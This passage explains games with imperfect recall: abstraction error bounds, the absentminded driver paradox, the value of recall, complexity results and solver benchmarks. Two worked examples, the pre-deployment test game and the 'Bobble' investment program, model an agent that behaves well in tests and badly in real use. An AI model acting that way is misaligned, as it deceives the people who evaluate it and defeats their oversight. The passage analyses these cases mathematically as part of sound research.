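Well-formed games allow no difference at all in the relative chance probabilities of the histories in two merged sets. Kroer and Sandholm relax this condition and charge for three kinds of difference between the sets:

- differences in the payoffs at paired endings
- differences in the chance probabilities of getting from the set to those endings
- differences in the beliefs over paired histories, given that play has reached each original set.

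In one example, two information sets contain two histories each, the belief in each history differs by 0.1 between the sets, and the largest payoff is 10. The penalty for the difference in beliefs is therefore (0.1 + 0.1) × 10 = 2.

The proof relies on the regret in conditional value at a merged set being a weighted average of the regrets at the original sets. The weights depend on the player's own policy, but for any weights, at least one original set has a regret no higher than the average. The other sets differ from that one by at most the three error terms, so their regrets can't be much higher.

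The sum of the charges along the player's path bounds the deviation gain in the full game. Like the earlier bound for small errors at every information set, this bound grows with the number of decisions in a row rather than the total number of information sets. It also weights payoff differences by their probability under chance. In poker, a pair of aces and a pair of kings beat almost the same hands, while a pair of twos loses to many more. Under Lanctot and colleagues' bound, which counts only the largest difference, aces differ from kings as much as from twos, because in both cases the winner changes for at least one opposing hand.

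Kroer and Sandholm's bound applies to any policies with low regret at every merged set, whichever algorithm produced them. Using it therefore doesn't require finding an equilibrium of the simplified game, a problem for which they know of no good algorithm.

Choosing which information sets to merge is NP-complete, even with one player and a tree of height two. If the sets lie at a single level and have payoffs on the same scale, it becomes a clustering problem in which the distance between two sets is the error assigned to merging them. In die-roll poker, Kroer and Sandholm merged 36 sets at the last level into eleven without loss, one for each possible total. The error bound was still smaller than the loss from always folding when they used eight sets, but it exceeded the largest payoff in the game when they used one or two.

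They also ran CFR on games with correlated dice, where merging changes the beliefs. In the hardest case, the sum of the two players' regrets in the full game levelled off at about 0.25, compared with 1 for always folding. But their printed formula for the correlation gives some pairs of rolls a negative probability, so it is unclear how strongly the dice were correlated.

Kroer and Sandholm cite examples in which refining a simplification, by splitting information sets it had merged, makes the resulting equilibrium policy worse in the full game.

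### The absentminded driver

In the games so far, no path visits an information set twice. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the best-known example where a path does. A driver's route has two intersections that look the same, and on reaching one, the driver cannot remember whether it is the first or the second. The payoff is 0 for exiting at the first, 4 for exiting at the second, and 1 for driving past both.

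A driver who continues with probability x at each intersection earns

4x(1 − x) + x² = 4x − 3x².

The expected payoff is highest at x = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. The two complete plans, always exit and always continue, earn 0 and 1, and choosing between them at random earns at most 1. A policy therefore beats every mixed strategy here, the reverse of the result in the guessing game.

Suppose the driver has decided to continue with probability x = 2/3 at each intersection, and arrives at one. The reach probabilities are 1 for the first intersection and 2/3 for the second. Their sum, 5/3, exceeds 1 because one trip can visit both, so it is the expected number of visits, not the probability of reaching the set. Dividing the first intersection's reach probability by this sum gives a belief of 3/5 that the driver is at the first.

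With that belief, the driver might reconsider the whole policy. Continuing with a new probability y at both intersections would pay 4y − 3y² from the first and 4 − 3y from the second. The expected payoff is

(3/5)(4y − 3y²) + (2/5)(4 − 3y),

which is highest at y = 1/3. By this calculation, changing the policy raises the expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8, although the driver has learned nothing unexpected. Yet a driver who used y = 1/3 from the start would earn only 1.

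Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that planning and acting call for different considerations, but that there is no paradox. At an intersection, they argue, the driver controls only the present action. If the driver continues with probability 2/3 at the other intersection, the comparison is:

- Continuing pays 2 on average from the first intersection and 1 from the second, for an expected payoff of (3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 8/5.
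- Exiting pays 0 from the first and 4 from the second, for an expected payoff of (2/5) × 4 = 8/5.

The driver has no reason to depart from 2/3, and no other probability passes this test.

| What the driver reconsiders | Belief in the first intersection | Result | Payoff if used from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both actions, with the belief held fixed | 3/5 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Both actions, revising the belief until it fits | 9/13 | 4/9 | 32/27 |
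| The present action only | 3/5 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

### What does the driver control?

The best argument for reconsidering both actions is that an information set allows only one action probability. No policy describes a driver who changes the present action and keeps the other. The reasoning that persuades the driver now would also persuade them at the other intersection, where everything looks the same. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, stressed in reply to their critics that their target had been the usual model of decisions with imperfect recall. The tree does not specify whether a driver who changes their mind does so once or twice.

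One objection is that a driver at the second intersection can't change what happened at the first. The belief of 3/5 also comes from the old policy, so the driver can't consistently keep it while changing that policy at both intersections. This objection is sound but incomplete, because revising the belief to match the new policy leads the driver to continue with probability 4/9, which is still worse than 2/3.

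The underlying error is double counting. The payoff from the first intersection, 4y − 3y², already includes every trip that goes on to the second. Adding a separate term for being at the second counts those trips again, which gives too much weight to exiting. The driver can avoid this by either changing both actions and calculating the payoff from the start of the trip, or changing one action and weighting each intersection by its reach probability. Both methods give y = 2/3.

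Counting visits also has the odd effect of changing the driver's beliefs at an intersection, even though the driver was certain to reach one. Before setting out, the driver expects to pass the first intersection with probability 2/3. At an intersection, the probability that the driver passes the first one on this trip rises to 2/5 + (3/5)(2/3) = 4/5. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, accept this and conclude that absentmindedness can change probabilities without any new information.

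Later authors named the two consistent tests after theories of rational choice. A policy is a CDT equilibrium, after causal decision theory, if the player cannot expect to gain by changing behavior at a single visit. It is an EDT equilibrium, after evidential decision theory, if the player cannot expect to gain, measured from the start of the game, by changing behavior at all visits to one information set. Every optimal policy passes both tests, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium, but neither converse holds. Picking at random in the matching game passes both tests but earns only half of the maximum payoff.

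The two tests can also disagree. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, describe an agent that faces up to two tests before being put to use and can't tell a test from the real thing. Each test takes place with probability 4/5, provided the agent has passed any earlier one. Bad behaviour pays 0 in a test and 10 in real use, while good behaviour in real use pays 1. An agent that behaves well with probability x therefore earns

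(0.2 + 0.16x + 0.64x²)(10 − 9x).

At x = 0 the expected payoff is 2, and behaving well on a single visit would lower it to 1.8, so always behaving badly is a CDT equilibrium. It is not an EDT equilibrium, because behaving well about 55% of the time raises the expected payoff to 2.43.

Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) trace such difficulties to unresolved conceptual questions that arise even with a single player. Under imperfect recall, an equilibrium in policies is no longer guaranteed to exist, and a perfect equilibrium is no longer guaranteed to be sequential.

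### What memory is worth

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, by Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, defines the value of recall as the player's payoff with perfect recall divided by the payoff without it. The driver would earn 4 with perfect recall, by continuing once and then exiting, so the value of recall is 4 ÷ (4/3) = 3. In the matching game it is 1, because a player who always picks left already earns the maximum. Forgetting makes that policy harder to find by local changes, but doesn't lower the payoff once the player has found it.

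To give a player perfect recall, Berker and colleagues split information sets only where the player's own earlier sets and actions differ. Splitting them further would also reveal things the player never knew. Suppose chance tosses a coin that the player never sees. On heads, picking left and then right earns a payoff of 3. On tails, picking right immediately earns 1. Every other sequence of actions earns 0, and the player can't tell any of the decisions apart.

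| What the player knows | Best play | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Left with probability 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Own earlier picks | Left, then right | 3/2 |
| Own earlier picks and the coin | The winning picks on each side | 2 |

The value of recall is 3/2 ÷ 2/3 = 9/4. The further rise to 2 is the value of seeing the coin.

Berker and colleagues prove that forgetting can lower the expected payoff of a single player who plays optimally only if the game involves absentmindedness or chance. The loss can be large in either case. If an absentminded player must pick left five times and then right five times to win, the best policy is to pick at random, which wins with probability 1/1,024. If chance selects one of n actions and the player must copy it twice but forgets it after the first time, the player succeeds with probability 1/n instead of 1.

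A general bound on the value of recall under absentmindedness uses the highest probability with which any policy can reach a given ending. The driver's best chance of reaching the exit worth 4 is 1/4, achieved by continuing half the time, so the value of recall is at most 4. The actual value is 3 because the best policy also earns something from driving past both exits.

With several players, better memory can hurt everyone. In another of Berker and colleagues' examples, Alice can keep a small amount of money, ε, or trust an investment program called Bobble, which starts with a free trial. If Bobble cheats in the trial, the game ends, Bobble gets 0 and Alice gets 2ε. If it cooperates, it goes on to handle her real money. Cooperating again pays Bobble 2 and Alice 1, while cheating pays Bobble 3 and Alice nothing. If Bobble can't tell the trial from the real investment, it earns 3x − x² on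 average by cooperating with probability x. This is highest at x = 1, so Alice can trust it. With perfect recall, Bobble would cooperate in the trial and then cheat. Alice therefore walks away, leaving Bobble with 0 instead of 2 and herself with ε instead of 1.

Computing the value of recall is NP-hard, even for a single player. So is choosing which few information sets to split when there is not enough memory for perfect recall.

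### How hard these games are

A linear program can solve any two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall in polynomial time. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that without perfect recall, deciding whether a player can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard. The problem remains hard with only one player, and even when the task is only to distinguish between a player who can reach a target payoff and one who must fall short of it by a fixed margin.

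A policy's payoff is a polynomial in its action probabilities because the probabilities along each history multiply. Switching to realization weights makes the payoff linear under perfect recall, but not when the player forgets. Tewolde and colleagues explain that maximising any polynomial over action probabilities amounts to solving some decision problem with imperfect recall, so these problems are as hard as polynomial optimisation in general.

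If both players in a zero-sum game forget, computing the best payoff a player can guarantee is even harder. Carminati and colleagues prove that it is Δ₂ᴾ-complete for mixed strategies and Σ₂ᴾ-complete for policies. Both classes contain NP and are probably larger.

Carminati and colleagues also give a practical method for mixed strategies in games without absentmindedness. They convert the game into an equivalent one with perfect recall, then represent each player's choices as a compact graph. Ignoring constants, the graph's size is at most

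(number of histories) · (b + 1)^(k+1),

where b is the largest number of actions at any decision and k measures how much information the player can forget. For 10,000 histories and two actions, this is 810,000 at k = 3 but about 1.8 billion at k = 10. The method therefore works well for slightly forgetful players or for teams whose members know almost the same things.

### Fast searches and certified answers

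Since optimal policies are hard to find, Tewolde and colleagues look for CDT equilibria instead, where no small change to the action probabilities raises the payoff to first order. They built 61 benchmark problems, including problems with tests before real use, random trees, and a version of Battleship in which the player forgets every shot that missed.

They applied regret matching to these problems, using the slope of the payoff with respect to each information set's own action probabilities instead of CFR's counterfactual values. This slope weights histories by full reach. In the matching game, a player whose first pick is left with probability 0.6 then has values of 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right, so regret matching moves towards left. It gets stuck only at an exact tie, and the experiments used random starting points.

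| Method | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it found the best payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, a commercial global solver | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Projected gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad, an adaptive gradient method | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| Regret matching, resetting negative regrets to zero | 90.2% | 70.5% |

"Best" here means the highest payoff that any of the tested methods found. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that regret matching consistently outperforms gradient descent, often by orders of magnitude. On a test problem with four million histories, for example, the version that resets negative regrets took 7 minutes and gradient descent took 45. But AMSGrad converged on more problems than any other method, though they tried 27 combinations of settings for it and reported the best one for each problem. Regret matching needs no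 tuning, a considerable advantage in practice.

These searches can stop at a poor policy. On one random tree with 42,000 histories, Gurobi found a payoff of 0.69 before its time ran out, while the local methods in the published comparison reached at most 0.65.

Zheng and colleagues offer a method that proves its answer optimal. To show that no policy earns more than t, it writes t minus the payoff as a sum of squares, plus terms that cannot be negative for valid probabilities. For the driver, one square is enough:

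4/3 − (4x − 3x²) = 3(x − 2/3)².

The right side is never negative and is zero only at x = 2/3, so no policy earns more than 4/3 and only x = 2/3 earns exactly that. In general, the method solves a series of increasingly large optimisation problems whose bounds approach the true maximum. For a single player without absentmindedness, it reaches the exact answer at a stage determined by the number of information sets. With several players, it searches for an equilibrium in policies and can certify that none exists, as in the guessing game.

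These certificates can take a long time to compute. With three actions per information set and payoffs of degree four, the method took 0.02 seconds for two sets but about 44 minutes for nine. With two sets and payoffs of degree 16, it took 28 minutes. Tewolde and colleagues' searches handled trees with millions of histories and, in some cases, hundreds of information sets.

Zheng and colleagues also used their certificates to check how often local search finds the optimum. They ran gradient ascent from 100 random starting points on each of 50 random games per setting. On average, 71% to 88% of the runs succeeded, depending on the setting, but the rate in individual games ranged from about 1% to almost 100%. Repeating a local search many times is therefore sensible, but it doesn't prove that the best result found is optimal.
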